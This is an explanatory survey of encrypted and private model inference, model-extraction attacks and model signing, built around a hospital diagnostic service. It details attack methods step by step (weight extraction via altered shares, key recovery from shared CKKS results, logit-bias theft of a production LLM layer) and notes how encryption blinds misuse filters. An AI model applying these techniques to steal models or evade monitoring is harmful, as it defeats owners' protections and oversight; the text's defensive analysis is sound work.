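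Themis, a system that Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, built for an eight-billion-weight language model, keeps the range small by repeated halving. The server divides all scores by 2 a few times, computes softmax on the small scores, and then undoes each halving with the identity

softmax(2*x*)ᵢ = softmax(*x*)ᵢ² / Σⱼ softmax(*x*)ⱼ².

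If the shares for the halved scores are 0.6 and 0.4, their squares are 0.36 and 0.16. Dividing each square by their sum, 0.52, gives 0.69 and 0.31, the shares for the full scores. Most of the model's 32 layers needed two rounds of this squaring and dividing, and the last layer needed five.

A polynomial that is accurate within its range can be badly wrong just outside it. Fan and colleagues measured the ranges on sample texts and widened them by a factor of 1.2, but they note that this cannot guarantee every later input will fit. The server can't detect a value outside the range because it handles only ciphertexts. The clinic would decrypt an answer that might be obviously wrong or might look like any other diagnosis. Before relying on such a system, the hospitals should test the polynomial version unencrypted on scans from unfamiliar machines and unusual patients.

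### Why the nonlinear steps cost so much

An unencrypted model spends most of its time multiplying by weight matrices. Under encryption, nonlinear steps often take most of the time instead. Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *ROSETTA* that these steps took more than 70 percent of the time needed to generate a token in CacheMir, an earlier CKKS system.

Part of the reason is that a model generates tokens one at a time, so the division in softmax works on a single number while the server still computes on all 32,768 slots. An accurate division over a wide range also takes many rounds of multiplication and frequent bootstrapping. In tests by Yu and colleagues, one such division took 45.5 seconds in CKKS and 4.8 seconds in TFHE, a different scheme that encrypts single numbers and can look up any function in a table. But using TFHE for every nonlinear step can reduce the model's accuracy,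 because a single table holds only about 2,000 entries. PEGASUS, an older system that does this, more than doubled the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. ROSETTA, which chooses a scheme for each step and combines several tables, raised it by 1.4 percent on average.

Linear steps, such as multiplication by weights, take a larger share of the time when the server processes a whole prompt at once and can fill the slots. In the system that Fan and colleagues started from, they took 76 percent of the time for a layer, largely because the server kept reformatting the same weights. After the redesign, they still took about half of the 11.1 seconds per layer. So nonlinear steps take most of the time mainly in MPC and when a model generates text token by token. Nonlinear steps also add some of the remaining time indirectly, because they use up levels and force the server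 to bootstrap.

Many systems therefore combine the two methods. *Secure Transformer Generation with Encrypted KV-Cache Reuse* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2026) describes how HE handles the multiplications by weights without sending data back and forth, while MPC handles the comparisons and exponentials, which HE could only approximate. One layer of the hospitals' classifier would run as follows.

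1. The server holds an encryption of the layer's input *x* under the clinic's key. It computes an encryption of *y* = *wx* + *b*, where *w* and *b* are the layer's weights.
2. It subtracts a random number *r* under encryption and sends the result to the clinic.
3. The clinic decrypts *y* − *r*. It and the server now hold shares of *y*.
4. They run an MPC protocol for ReLU, which leaves each with a share of the output.
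5. The clinic encrypts its share and sends it back. The server adds its own share under encryption and starts the next layer.

### How fast it is

With Themis, Fan and colleagues ran the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on an encrypted input of 128 tokens. One pass through all 32 layers, which produces one new token, took 366.4 seconds, excluding the client's own work, and used 58.9 GiB of memory on one NVIDIA H100 GPU. With an older way of arranging the data, the pass took 1,651.9 seconds on the same hardware.

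An H100 can read this model's weights from memory in about five milliseconds, and an unencrypted pass takes only slightly longer, so encryption slows the model by a factor in the tens of thousands. The effect of encryption on quality is less certain. Replacing the nonlinear steps with polynomials raised perplexity from 12.67 to 12.79 on eight short text samples, but that test was unencrypted. The paper's table still has placeholders for the encrypted results. The only evidence from encrypted runs is a single prompt, for which all three runs gave the expected next token.

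In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) compared 62 systems published since 2022 for running transformers, the type of model behind current language models, on protected data. They compared every pair on eight points, including what the systems keep secret, whom they trust and what their timings include. Of the 1,891 pairs, 395 ran a comparable kind of model, and only one pair matched on every point. One team in that pair had deliberately rebuilt the other's system, and the two papers still differ on whether to count the user's preparation time.

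A claim that one system is ten times as fast as another is therefore hard to interpret by itself. Das and colleagues found real cryptographic progress in 49 of the 62 papers, but the reported speedups always came partly from other changes, such as a simpler model, different hardware or a measurement that counted less of the work.

They also found that the largest model run under full cryptographic protection grew from 0.34 billion weights in 2022 to 13 billion in 2024 and has not grown since. They left out a system with 70 billion weights because it encrypts only part of the computation. They extrapolated from four systems to estimate the resources that models of that size would need under full protection.

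| System | Method | What the time covers | Per token, 7–13 billion weights | Projected, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two parties, with keys from a trusted dealer | Only the work after the keys arrive | 23–38 seconds | About 115 seconds |
| PUMA | Secret sharing among three servers | Everything, on a fast local network | 164 seconds | About 27 minutes |
| BumbleBee | HE and MPC between two parties | Everything | 832 seconds | About 2.3 hours |
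| NEXUS | HE only | Average over a batch of 32 queries | 52 seconds | About 7.6 minutes |

The two fastest projections, for SIGMA and NEXUS, leave out long delays. SIGMA would need about 1.4 terabytes of fresh keys for each query, which would take about 20 minutes to send over a fast local network. NEXUS would take about four hours to answer a single query that wasn't part of a batch. An unencrypted model of this size needs tens of milliseconds per token, so Das and colleagues put the slowdown at three to five orders of magnitude. They extrapolate to models more than five times the size of the largest anyone has measured, and present their projections as order-of-magnitude estimates.

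Themis is consistent with these figures. Its model has eight billion weights, which is below the 13-billion mark. If its time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a 70-billion-weight model would take about 53 minutes per pass, well within the projected range. Themis adds the ability to do the work on one GPU in a single request, without a dealer, a second server or constant traffic with the client.

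These figures are less discouraging for the hospitals than for a chatbot company. Image classifiers are far smaller than language models and give their answer in one pass. A clinic that can wait until the next morning for a diagnosis can use a protocol that takes minutes.

### Whose secrets a system protects

"Private inference" can mean that the client's input is secret, that the model is secret, or both. Das and colleagues found that 49 of the 62 systems were designed to protect both. But model privacy in these systems usually means that the client doesn't learn the weights. The server may read them, because the designers assume that it belongs to the model's owner.

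The hospitals rent their server from a cloud operator. In Themis the weights are unencrypted on the server, and Fan and colleagues treat them as public. If the hospitals used Themis, the operator could no longer read the scans but could copy the model. The same is true of most hybrid protocols. To hide the weights from the operator as well, the hospitals could encrypt them, split them between two companies as in the example above, or run the HE server inside a TEE. With the last option, both HE and the TEE would protect the scans, but only the TEE would protect the weights.

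A paper's introduction can claim more protection than its threat model covers. Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues write at the start of their paper that their system, CryptoGen, protects both the prompt and the model's parameters. Their threat model, which states what an attacker may do, lists only the client's prompt and the outputs as confidential. It also assumes a semi-honest server that does not collude with the client.

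### Clients who break the rules

The hybrid protocol described above is secure only if the clinic is semi-honest. In step 3 the clinic holds a share of a hidden number, and nothing forces it to use that share unchanged. In the example with 7 split into 60 and 48, entering 61 instead of 60 turns the 7 into an 8, and the other party cannot tell. A dishonest clinic can therefore shift any number that goes into or out of a nonlinear step and see how this affects the diagnosis.

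*Muse* (2021) exploited this against services that return a score for every class. The client chooses shifts that make the whole model behave like a system of linear equations, then solves for the weights. *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) showed that the final label alone is enough for an attack, which reads the hidden numbers one at a time.

1. The client adds shifts until the model is exactly undecided between "healthy" and "diseased". The smallest further change to the final scores would now tip the label.
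2. It picks a hidden number just before a ReLU. Say this number is −3, which ReLU turns into 0. If the client adds 2, the output is still 0 and the tie remains. If it adds 4, a 1 gets through and the tie breaks.
3. By narrowing down the shift at which the tie breaks, the client finds the value 3 and so learns that the hidden number is −3. For a positive number, it subtracts a shift before the ReLU and adds the same shift back afterwards. The two cancel out until the number drops below zero.
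4. To read the weights, the client first forces all inputs of a layer to zero, which makes the output equal to *b*. It then sets one input to 1, and the output changes by exactly one weight.

On ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, Chen and Fan needed fewer than 50 queries per weight on average, with an average error below 0.03 percent. The attack handles each layer separately, so a deeper model is no safer.

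The protocol leaks more than an ordinary unencrypted service would. Chen and Fan note that a client who sees only plain answers can at best build a model that behaves identically, because different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. With the SEEK attack, the client gets the actual weights by altering numbers in the middle of the computation. A trusted party would never allow this, so the protocol does not match the ideal functionality when the client is malicious.

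Every message looks valid to the server, but the server can count them. ResNet-18 has more than 11 million weights, so copying all of them at up to 50 queries each could take hundreds of millions of queries. Muse needs far fewer, about one query per *n* weights if the service returns scores for *n* classes. However, Chen and Fan list it only for models of up to ten layers. If the hospitals have to use a semi-honest protocol, they should return only labels and cap the number of queries.

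### A server that works with a client

To keep the weights from the cloud operator, the hospitals could use multi-key HE. They encrypt the weights under their own key, the clinic encrypts its scan under another, and the operator computes on both. Decrypting the result requires both keys. The hospitals apply theirs first, and the clinic completes the decryption.

Sperling and Kulkarni (2025), in *SONNI*, describe what they call the Silver Platter attack, in which an operator and a clinic work together to steal the model. The operator returns the encrypted weights in place of the encrypted diagnosis. The hospitals cannot see what they are helping to decrypt, so they apply their key as usual, and the clinic reads the weights. The operator and clinic can repeat this until they have the whole model, and each query looks normal to the hospitals. The hospitals could inspect each result before releasing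 it, but then they would see the patient's diagnosis.

Their defence, SONNI, hides test values in slots that only the hospitals know. The operator has to compute a second function of the same form on these values alongside the diagnosis. The hospitals know the correct result and check it through a protocol that doesn't show them the diagnosis. If the check fails, they withhold their part of the decryption. For a model with 32,000 weights, Sperling and Kulkarni calculate that a cheating operator would escape detection with a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁸, and that the defence reduces the number of scans per batch by 0.2 percent. Such a model is tiny, and the overhead for one with millions of weights is not clear from these figures.

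### Sharing a decrypted result can reveal the key

CKKS has a weakness that shows up only after decryption. Li and Micciancio described it in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (2021). In simplified form, a ciphertext consists of a random number *a* and the number

*b* = *as* + *m* + *e*,

where *s* is the secret key, *m* the message and *e* a small random error. Take *s* = 9, *a* = 8, *m* = 20 and *e* = 1, again modulo 101. Then *b* = 72 + 21 = 93. The key holder subtracts *as* = 72 and gets 21, which CKKS returns as the approximate result.

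Someone who has the ciphertext (8, 93) and learns the result 21 can subtract 21 from 93 to get 8*s* = 72, so the key *s* is 9. An exact scheme would round the error away and return 20. The attacker's equation would then contain an unknown error, and the encryption relies on large systems of such equations being hard to solve. Real keys have thousands of coefficients instead of one number, but the algebra is the same.

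A clinic that keeps its results to itself is safe from this attack. But if it sends the decrypted scores back to the cloud operator, perhaps to help monitor the model's accuracy, the operator can combine them with the matching ciphertexts it still holds to work out the clinic's key. It can then decrypt every scan the clinic has sent under that key. Everyone can follow the protocol throughout, and the clinic sees no sign that its key has been stolen.

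The remedy is to add fresh random noise to each result before anyone else sees it, and several encryption libraries introduced this after the discovery. The noise has to be large enough to hide the error *e*, so the shared results become less precise. In 2022, Li, Micciancio, Schultz and Sorrell worked out how much noise is provably enough. Guo and colleagues showed in 2024 that some implementations were still vulnerable because they based the noise on the typical error rather than the largest possible one. A buyer should ask whether decrypted results ever leave the key holder and, if so, how the vendor chose the amount of noise.

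### Shuffling and splitting instead of encrypting

Some systems avoid the overhead of cryptography by disguising the data. In a shuffling scheme, one party shows the model's intermediate numbers in a secret order to another party, which can apply ReLU to each number without knowing where it belongs. In a splitting scheme, the client runs the first few layers itself and sends the intermediate numbers to the server unencrypted.

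Neither method hides the numbers themselves. Anyone who sees (5, 3, 4) in shuffled order still knows the largest value, the sum and how often each value occurs, and can compare these across many queries. With splitting, a server that knows the first layers can search for an input that would produce the numbers it received. Das and colleagues cite two attacks published in 2026. One recovered weights despite shuffling, and the other reconstructed users' inputs from the numbers in a split model. The partial TEE designs in the previous section failed in a similar way. If a vendor promises private inference on a very large model at nearly normal speed without trusted hardware, it is probably using one of these methods, and the hospitals should ask for a security proof.

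### The price of security against malicious parties

Of the 62 systems in the audit, 55 assume semi-honest parties and only four protect against malicious ones. A common way to do so is to attach a tag to every shared number. Suppose the tag is the number multiplied by a secret key, 20, modulo 101. The number 7 then has the tag 39, because 7 × 20 = 140 and 140 − 101 = 39. A clinic that changes the 7 to an 8 would have to raise the tag by 20, but it doesn't know the key, so its chance of guessing right is 1 in 101. With a realistically large modulus, the chance is negligible. Tags stop Muse and SEEK, but the parties have to carry them through the entire computation and prepare tagged triples in advance.

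Dong, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion*, try a more efficient defense against a malicious server. The client submits several copies of each input, shuffled together with public examples whose correct answers it knows. To cheat undetected, the server would have to give the same wrong answer to every copy of an input and answer the public examples correctly, without knowing which is which. The public examples also expose a server that uses a poor model. Fusion ran 48 times as fast as LevioSA, a general protocol with malicious security, and needed about a thirtieth of the communication. Dong and colleagues report that inference on ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, took 8.7 minutes and 10.1 GiB of traffic over a long-distance network.

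They also found Fusion slightly faster than a well-known semi-honest protocol. Its protection still adds computation, because Fusion runs a semi-honest protocol on extra inputs. It also assumes a semi-honest client and would not protect against SEEK. The hospitals trust their own program but have reason to distrust the clinics, which is the reverse of the situation Fusion was built for. They need protection against malicious clients, for which Chen and Fan point to Muse's own defence and two later protocols. A clinic that wants evidence that its answer came from the right model can use checks like Fusion's or the proofs described in a later section.

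### Checking what a product promises

Das and colleagues propose a standard card for listing each system's assumptions. A buyer can fill in a shorter version from the threat model and test description. For Themis, it would look like this:

| Question | Answer for Themis | What it means for the hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| What stays secret, and from whom? | The client's input and everything computed from it, from the server | The cloud operator can copy the weights |
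| May anyone break the rules? | No, the server is semi-honest | A dishonest operator could answer with another model |
| Who must not collude? | No second server or dealer is involved, and only the client has the key | Other clinics cannot help the operator read a scan |
| What remains visible? | The model's design, the input's length and the running time | The operator can count a clinic's queries |
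| Is it the original model? | No, polynomials replace the nonlinear steps | They must measure accuracy again on their own scans |
| What does the reported time include? | The server's work for one pass | A clinic waits longer than the reported time |

If the documents don't answer the first question, the hospitals have a reason not to buy the system. If the second is unanswered, they should assume the system is designed for semi-honest parties, as almost all published systems are.

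## Model theft through the answers a service gives

A clinic that collects enough of the hospitals' predictions can build its own copy of the model, stop paying the hospitals and compete with them. Even a perfect protocol does not prevent this. The number of predictions the clinic needs depends on the kind of model and on how much information each answer contains.

### Copying a linear model

Take a model with two inputs, *a* and *b*, that returns the score

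*f*(*a*, *b*) = 2*a* − 3*b* + 1.

The customer knows that the model is linear but doesn't know the numbers 2, −3 and 1. Three queries are enough to find them.

1. The answer at (0, 0) is 1, which is the constant.
2. The answer at (1, 0) is 3. Subtracting the constant gives 2, the weight of *a*.
3. The answer at (0, 1) is −2. Subtracting the constant gives −3, the weight of *b*.

A linear model with *d* inputs has *d* weights and a constant, so *d* + 1 queries recover it. Extra classes don't raise this number, because each answer then contains a score for every class. Returning a probability instead of a score doesn't prevent this. The usual conversion for two classes is *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^−*f*), and the customer can reverse it by computing ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). At (0, 0) the service would return 0.731, and ln(0.731/0.269) gives the original score of 1.

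Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues described this attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü tried it in *HE-OFT* (2026) on the last layer of several text classifiers. The layer has 768 inputs, and with 769 answers they made a copy that agreed with the original on all test inputs.

Language models also end in a linear layer, which turns a few thousand hidden numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A user can't choose the hidden numbers, so the three-query method doesn't work directly. But if there were only two hidden numbers, *h*₁ and *h*₂, every list of scores would have the form *h*₁*u* + *h*₂*v*, where the lists *u* and *v* stay the same. An attacker who collects many lists of scores can count how many independent lists they are made of, which is the width of the hidden layer. The collected scores also give the layer's weights,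 up to a change of coordinates.

In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this idea in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. The interface they attacked returned log-probabilities and had a setting called logit bias, which lets a user raise the score of a chosen token. By combining the two, they could learn token scores that the interface did not normally show. According to Kanpak and colleagues, recovering the model's last layer cost a few tens of dollars, and the operators then restricted using the two features together. The attack did not recover earlier layers.

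### How kinks reveal the hidden layers

Hidden layers are harder to copy because they are not linear, but a network that uses ReLU consists of linear pieces, and an attacker can work out its weights from the places where the pieces meet. A neuron in such a network adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then applies ReLU. Suppose a network has one neuron and returns 5·ReLU(2*a* − 3*b* + 1).

1. The attacker keeps *b* at 0 and varies *a*. The output stays at 0 until *a* = −0.5 and then rises with slope 10. He can find this kink by binary search, because the output is a straight line everywhere else.
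2. At the kink he measures how much the slope changes in each direction. It changes by 10 for *a* and by −15 for *b*, so the weights are in the ratio 1 to −1.5.
3. The neuron's sum is zero at the kink, where *a* = −0.5 and *b* = 0. With weights 1 and −1.5, the constant must be 0.5.

The attacker now has 10·ReLU(*a* − 1.5*b* + 0.5). He can't tell that the original weights were 2 and −3, but his copy gives the same answer as the original to every query.

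In a larger network, the attacker searches for kinks along random lines through the input space, as *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) describes. Other neurons also contribute to the slope, but their contributions don't change at this kink, so the change in slope isolates one neuron. After recovering the first layer, he can compute its output for any input and attack the second layer in the same way. One kink may not reveal all of a neuron's weights, because a weight has no effect while the neuron that feeds it is inactive. The attacker therefore groups kinks from the same neuron and combines the information from them. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes how to revise this grouping as more kinks are found, and presents the method as a break of a defence called TraintoDefend.

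The sign of the weights is harder to find. ReLU(*z*) and ReLU(−*z*) differ only by *z*, which is linear, so both have a kink in the same place with the same change of slope. In the one-neuron example, the attacker can see where the neuron is inactive because the output is flat on that side, but in a large network the other neurons' contributions hide the flat side.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, copied a digit-recognition network with 100,000 weights in under an hour, using about three million queries that returned the network's scores. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most 0.00000003. But in general, finding the signs of the weights took exponential time. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) removed this obstacle in theory, but in practice the attacks did not get past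 the third hidden layer. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) reached deeper layers with better sign recovery and more precise arithmetic. Rounding errors remain the main limit on its full attack.

The 2023 attack also works on convolutional networks, the usual type for images, because they are a special case of the networks above. It doesn't work on networks that use smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, which have no kinks. The hospitals still shouldn't choose a smooth function as a defence, because Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues published *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* in 2026.

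### When the service returns only a label

If the answer is only "healthy" or "diseased", the attacker can search for the boundary where the answer changes. Suppose the linear model from the beginning returns "diseased" when 2*a* − 3*b* + 1 is positive. With *b* = 0, the answer changes somewhere between *a* = −1 and *a* = 0. By halving this interval 20 times, the attacker locates the change at *a* = −0.5, to within a millionth. With *a* = 0, the same search finds the change at *b* = 1/3. The line through these two points is the model's boundary, 2*a* − 3*b* + 1 = 0.

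The attacker still doesn't know the scale, because 4*a* − 6*b* + 2 gives the same labels. With 768 inputs, he would need 768 such searches, or about 15,000 labels, compared with only 769 scores.

In a ReLU network, the decision boundary bends wherever it crosses a point at which a neuron switches on or off, so the attacker follows the boundary looking for bends. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) traces how this attack developed. The first version, in 2024, needed exponential time to find the signs. A polynomial-time version followed in 2025, but the team behind it tested the sign step on trained networks by reading the networks' internal states. The team later ran the whole attack from labels alone, on a network with 32 inputs, three hidden layers of 32 neurons and artificial weights that did not come from training.

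*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) qualifies the claim that the attack runs in polynomial time. It found that a single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack. Finding an input that switches the neuron off becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks, so the paper proposes recovering that neuron's weights from later layers instead.

Ito and colleagues report the first full label-only attack on trained deep networks. They find the signs from boundary points the attacker has already collected, so this step needs no further queries. Their networks had 784 inputs and 16 neurons per hidden layer. The attack took about 5.3 billion queries with four hidden layers, or two months at a thousand queries per second. With six layers it took about 106 billion, or more than three years at the same rate. The copies gave the same label as the originals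 on at least 98 percent of test inputs, but these inputs were random noise rather than images.

The four-layer network has only about 13,500 weights, while ResNet-18 has about 800 times as many. The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the network's design and can submit any real numbers as input, and that the service computes with high precision. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026), both from September, address the assumption that the design is known. A month earlier, *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) still listed label-only attacks on convolutional networks with max pooling, a common way of shrinking an image between layers, as an open problem.

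### Exact copies and imitations

A thief who wants to sell diagnoses can train his own model on the service's answers, without having the weights of the hospitals' model. Sanyal, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto-Secure Machine Learning (PSML)*, distinguish such a copy's accuracy, which is how often it is right, from its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the original, including the original's mistakes. A thief who plans to attack the hospitals' model needs high fidelity, because a scan that fools the copy is then more likely to fool the original.

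Models with different weights can behave identically, so high fidelity does not show that the thief has recovered the weights. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, built copies of small artificial networks that agreed with the originals on 98.9 to 99.9 percent of 5,000 new inputs. For two classifiers of small colour photographs, the copies agreed with the originals only 56 and 58 percent of the time, even though they were built using the originals' internal values, which a customer would not have.

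An attacker may need few queries to copy a model. Sanyal and colleagues attacked a service that chooses among several models according to the speed and accuracy a customer requests. They first worked out which requests would reach the model they wanted, then copied it. With 4,000 queries in total, their copy came within one percentage point of what an attacker could achieve with direct access to that model.

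Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and developers use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That same month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make its Gemini model reveal its reasoning. These are the companies' own figures, and it is unclear how much the collected answers improved the other models.

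### Which defences work

Rounding the scores gives little protection to a simple model. If the weight of *a* were 2.37 and the service rounded to whole numbers, the answer at (1000, 0) would be 2,371, which still gives the weight to two decimal places. Limiting the size of inputs prevents this shortcut, but the attacker can then search for the input at which the rounded answer changes from 2 to 3, just as he searches for the point where a label changes. Rounding should be more effective against exact recovery of deep networks, where small errors build up from layer to layer. Accepting only ordinary images with 256 brightness levels would also hinder that attack, which needs very fine changes to the input. Neither measure gives much protection against imitation.

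Returning only labels removes more information, but it also hides from doctors how confident the model is. Query limits work well when theft takes far more queries than normal use, as with the billions needed to recover a model exactly from labels. They fail when a few thousand queries are enough, or when the attacker can open many accounts. The hospitals could require proof that each account belongs to a real clinic and apply a single limit to all clinics with the same owner.

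Random errors in the answers harm honest customers more than thieves. An attacker can average out errors over many queries, while a clinic may act on a single wrong diagnosis. If the service gives a wrong answer with probability ρ, below one half, a theorem that Kanpak and colleagues cite limits the increase in the attacker's queries to a factor of

8/(1 − 2ρ)²

times a logarithm. With one wrong answer in ten, the first part is 12.5. In their own test on AG-News, a set of news articles in four classes, enough noise to cut the copy's fidelity to 77 percent also cut the service's accuracy to 37 percent. Always guessing the most common class would have been right 49 percent of the time.

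Sanyal and colleagues tried adding noise to the choice of model instead of to the answer. This lowered the copy's accuracy by at most 9.8 percent and its fidelity by at most 4.8 percent. They considered the service acceptable if it met customers' requirements for speed and accuracy on more than 80 percent of queries, so nearly 20 percent could fall short, which is a large loss of service for so little protection.

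Other defences depend on reading the queries. The service can check whether a customer's queries look like a systematic sweep rather than a normal stream of patient scans. It can then block the account, give misleading answers to unusual inputs or require the customer to complete a long computation before each answer. A thief who submits real scans at a normal rate is hard to distinguish from a clinic.

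A watermark may help to prove theft but doesn't prevent it. The service gives altered answers to a few secretly chosen inputs, and the owner later checks whether a suspected copy repeats them. The choice has to depend on the input, so that asking again returns the same altered answer. In a diagnostic service, an altered answer is a wrong diagnosis. The hospitals would therefore have to limit the watermark to inputs that can't come from patients, but then a thief who trains only on real scans would never copy it.

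### HE-OFT: a model that nobody holds

HE-OFT, which Kanpak and colleagues published in October 2026, lets organisations train a classifier together without any of them receiving it. The ten hospitals could use it as follows.

1. Each hospital starts with the same public, pretrained model. It trains a small add-on and a last linear layer on its own records, and keeps the add-on.
2. It encrypts the changes to its last layer with CKKS and uploads them once. The hospitals hold shares of the decryption key, and in the tested version all ten must cooperate to decrypt anything.
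3. The server combines the ten encrypted contributions. For each class, a hospital with more examples has more influence. The resulting layer remains encrypted.
4. To get a diagnosis, a hospital runs the public model on the scan itself, with or without its add-on. It encrypts the 768 numbers that come out and sends them to the server.
5. The server applies the encrypted layer and finds the highest score in a knockout tournament of encrypted comparisons.
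6. The hospitals jointly convert the winning label to the asking hospital's key. Only that hospital can read it.

Kanpak and colleagues tested four text tasks and one image task, mostly with ten participants whose data was spread unevenly across the classes. They measured how much effort theft took on three of the text tasks. An attacker submitted numbers of his choice in step 4 and trained a copy of the model on the labels he got back.

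| Task | One participant alone | HE-OFT | Same training, model released | All data pooled | Label queries for a copy with 90% fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, 4 classes | 48% | 67% | 74% | 92% | 12,000 |
| DBpedia, 14 classes | 45% | 79% | 93% | 99% | 50,000 |
| Banking77, 77 classes | 25% | 69% | 76% | 92% | 200,000 |

A single participant gains a lot from joining, but a classifier trained on the pooled data would be far better. On AG-News and Banking77, most of that difference comes from splitting the data among ten participants rather than from keeping the model secret.

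One query took 443 seconds with four classes and 1,713 seconds with a hundred, on a single processor core. Projections from one measured operation put the times on a GPU at about 56 and 255 seconds. Finding the highest score takes nearly all the time. If the service returned the scores, a four-class query would take 2.6 seconds, but 769 queries would then be enough to copy the layer. Returning labels instead of scores makes each answer about 170 times slower and raises the number of queries needed for a 90 percent copy by a factor of 16 to 260.

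Theft remains possible, so HE-OFT also limits each participant's queries. For *C* classes, *d* inputs and a copy that disagrees with the original on a share *ε* of inputs, the measurements roughly fit

*Q* ≈ 0.4 *Cd*/*ε*.

The hospitals' classifier has two classes. If the formula also holds there, which Kanpak and colleagues did not test, a copy with 90 percent fidelity would take about 6,100 queries, or about 680 from each of nine colluding hospitals. A hospital that diagnoses 30 patients a day would reach that number in just over three weeks, so a limit low enough to prevent theft would also stop normal use. An attacker may need even fewer queries, because the measured attack is simple. Kanpak and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on boundary searches need fewer queries when the attacker wants a very precise copy.

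HE-OFT also depends on an honest server. A malicious server could submit part of the encrypted layer for decryption in place of a label, as in the Silver Platter attack. With four classes, the whole layer fits in one ciphertext, so a single unchecked request could reveal it. In the tested version, a server working with one participant could also recover the shared key by repeating the same query about 500,000 times and averaging out the noise. Kanpak and colleagues recommend rejecting duplicate queries and adding much more noise. The added noise leaves the labels unchanged but still falls short of what their security proof requires.

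Finally, HE-OFT answers only the organisations that trained the model. The hospitals would have to extend it before they could sell predictions to clinics.

### Monitoring queries that nobody can read

Encryption that hides patients' scans from the server also hides an attacker's queries. Kanpak and colleagues argue that monitoring, misleading answers, adjustable computation requirements and watermarks all fail under homomorphic encryption, because each requires the server to read the query. Secure encryption, by definition, prevents the server from telling a suspicious query from an innocent one by looking at the ciphertext.

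The server can still see who sends each query, when they send it, and whether its ciphertext exactly repeats an earlier one. So it can count queries, but a dishonest server may miscount. If all ten hospitals must take part in every decryption, each can keep its own count. Otherwise, they need a separate metering service they all trust.

The hospitals could still run a monitor under encryption and jointly decrypt only its verdict, "normal" or "suspicious". But comparing each query with earlier ones would be very slow, since a single round of comparisons in HE-OFT already takes minutes on one core. Kanpak and colleagues mention using a slightly different random version of the last layer for each answer, which doesn't require reading queries. They did not test this, and a known attack defeats it by making more queries.

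The same problem affects filters against misuse. Providers of language models often use a second model to check prompts and answers for misuse, such as requests for help with writing malware. With HE, the provider can read neither. Refusals that the model learned in training still work, because the server computes them as part of the encrypted answer. But the provider can't see that a customer has tried a hundred versions of a forbidden request, so it has no reason to close the account. Customers can easily remove a filter that runs on their own computer. A filter inside the encrypted computation could replace a harmful answer with a refusal, but the provider still wouldn't learn of the attempt unless the customer helped to decrypt the filter's result.

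A TEE allows both secrecy and monitoring, because the monitor can run inside it beside the model and send the hospitals only an alert or an instruction to block an account. The scans stay secret only if the TEE is secure. Attestation covers the monitor as well as the model. The clinics and hospitals must agree on what an alert may contain, because a detailed one could reveal a patient's data. The hospitals must also prevent the cloud operator from restarting the monitor with an old copy of its records that omits some of a thief's queries.

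## Proving which model ran and that nobody altered it

Query limits protect the hospitals from the clinics, but the clinics also face risks. A clinic pays for a diagnosis, receives one word and can't see which model produced it. Someone may have altered the weights file before it reached the server, the cloud operator may be running a cheaper model, or the hospitals may not have trained the model the way they claim.

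### Signing the file

Users can detect a changed file by comparing its hash with the original's, but only if they know the original hash is genuine. A digital signature establishes this. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes a common format for signing models, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) introduced in June 2025. The hospitals could use the format as follows.

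1. A program hashes every file that belongs to the model. It writes each file's path and hash into a list called a manifest, a step that Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes.
2. The hospitals sign the manifest. According to OpenSSF, they can use an ordinary key pair, a certificate or Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to the account the signer logs in with and records it in a public log.
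3. Whoever loads the model hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest, and checks that the signature is valid and comes from the hospitals. Anyone can make a valid signature in his own name, so the last check is essential.

This procedure detects a change to even a single weight, whether an attacker makes it on a download site or on the operator's disks. It doesn't detect an attacker who has taken over the hospitals' signing account, though the hospitals may notice a signature in the public log that they didn't make. An old version with a known fault also passes, because its signature is still valid.

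NVIDIA has signed all its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes how Google's open-source security team helped build the signing format into NGC and Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of the signing software, but the listing for *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still labels the package as alpha.

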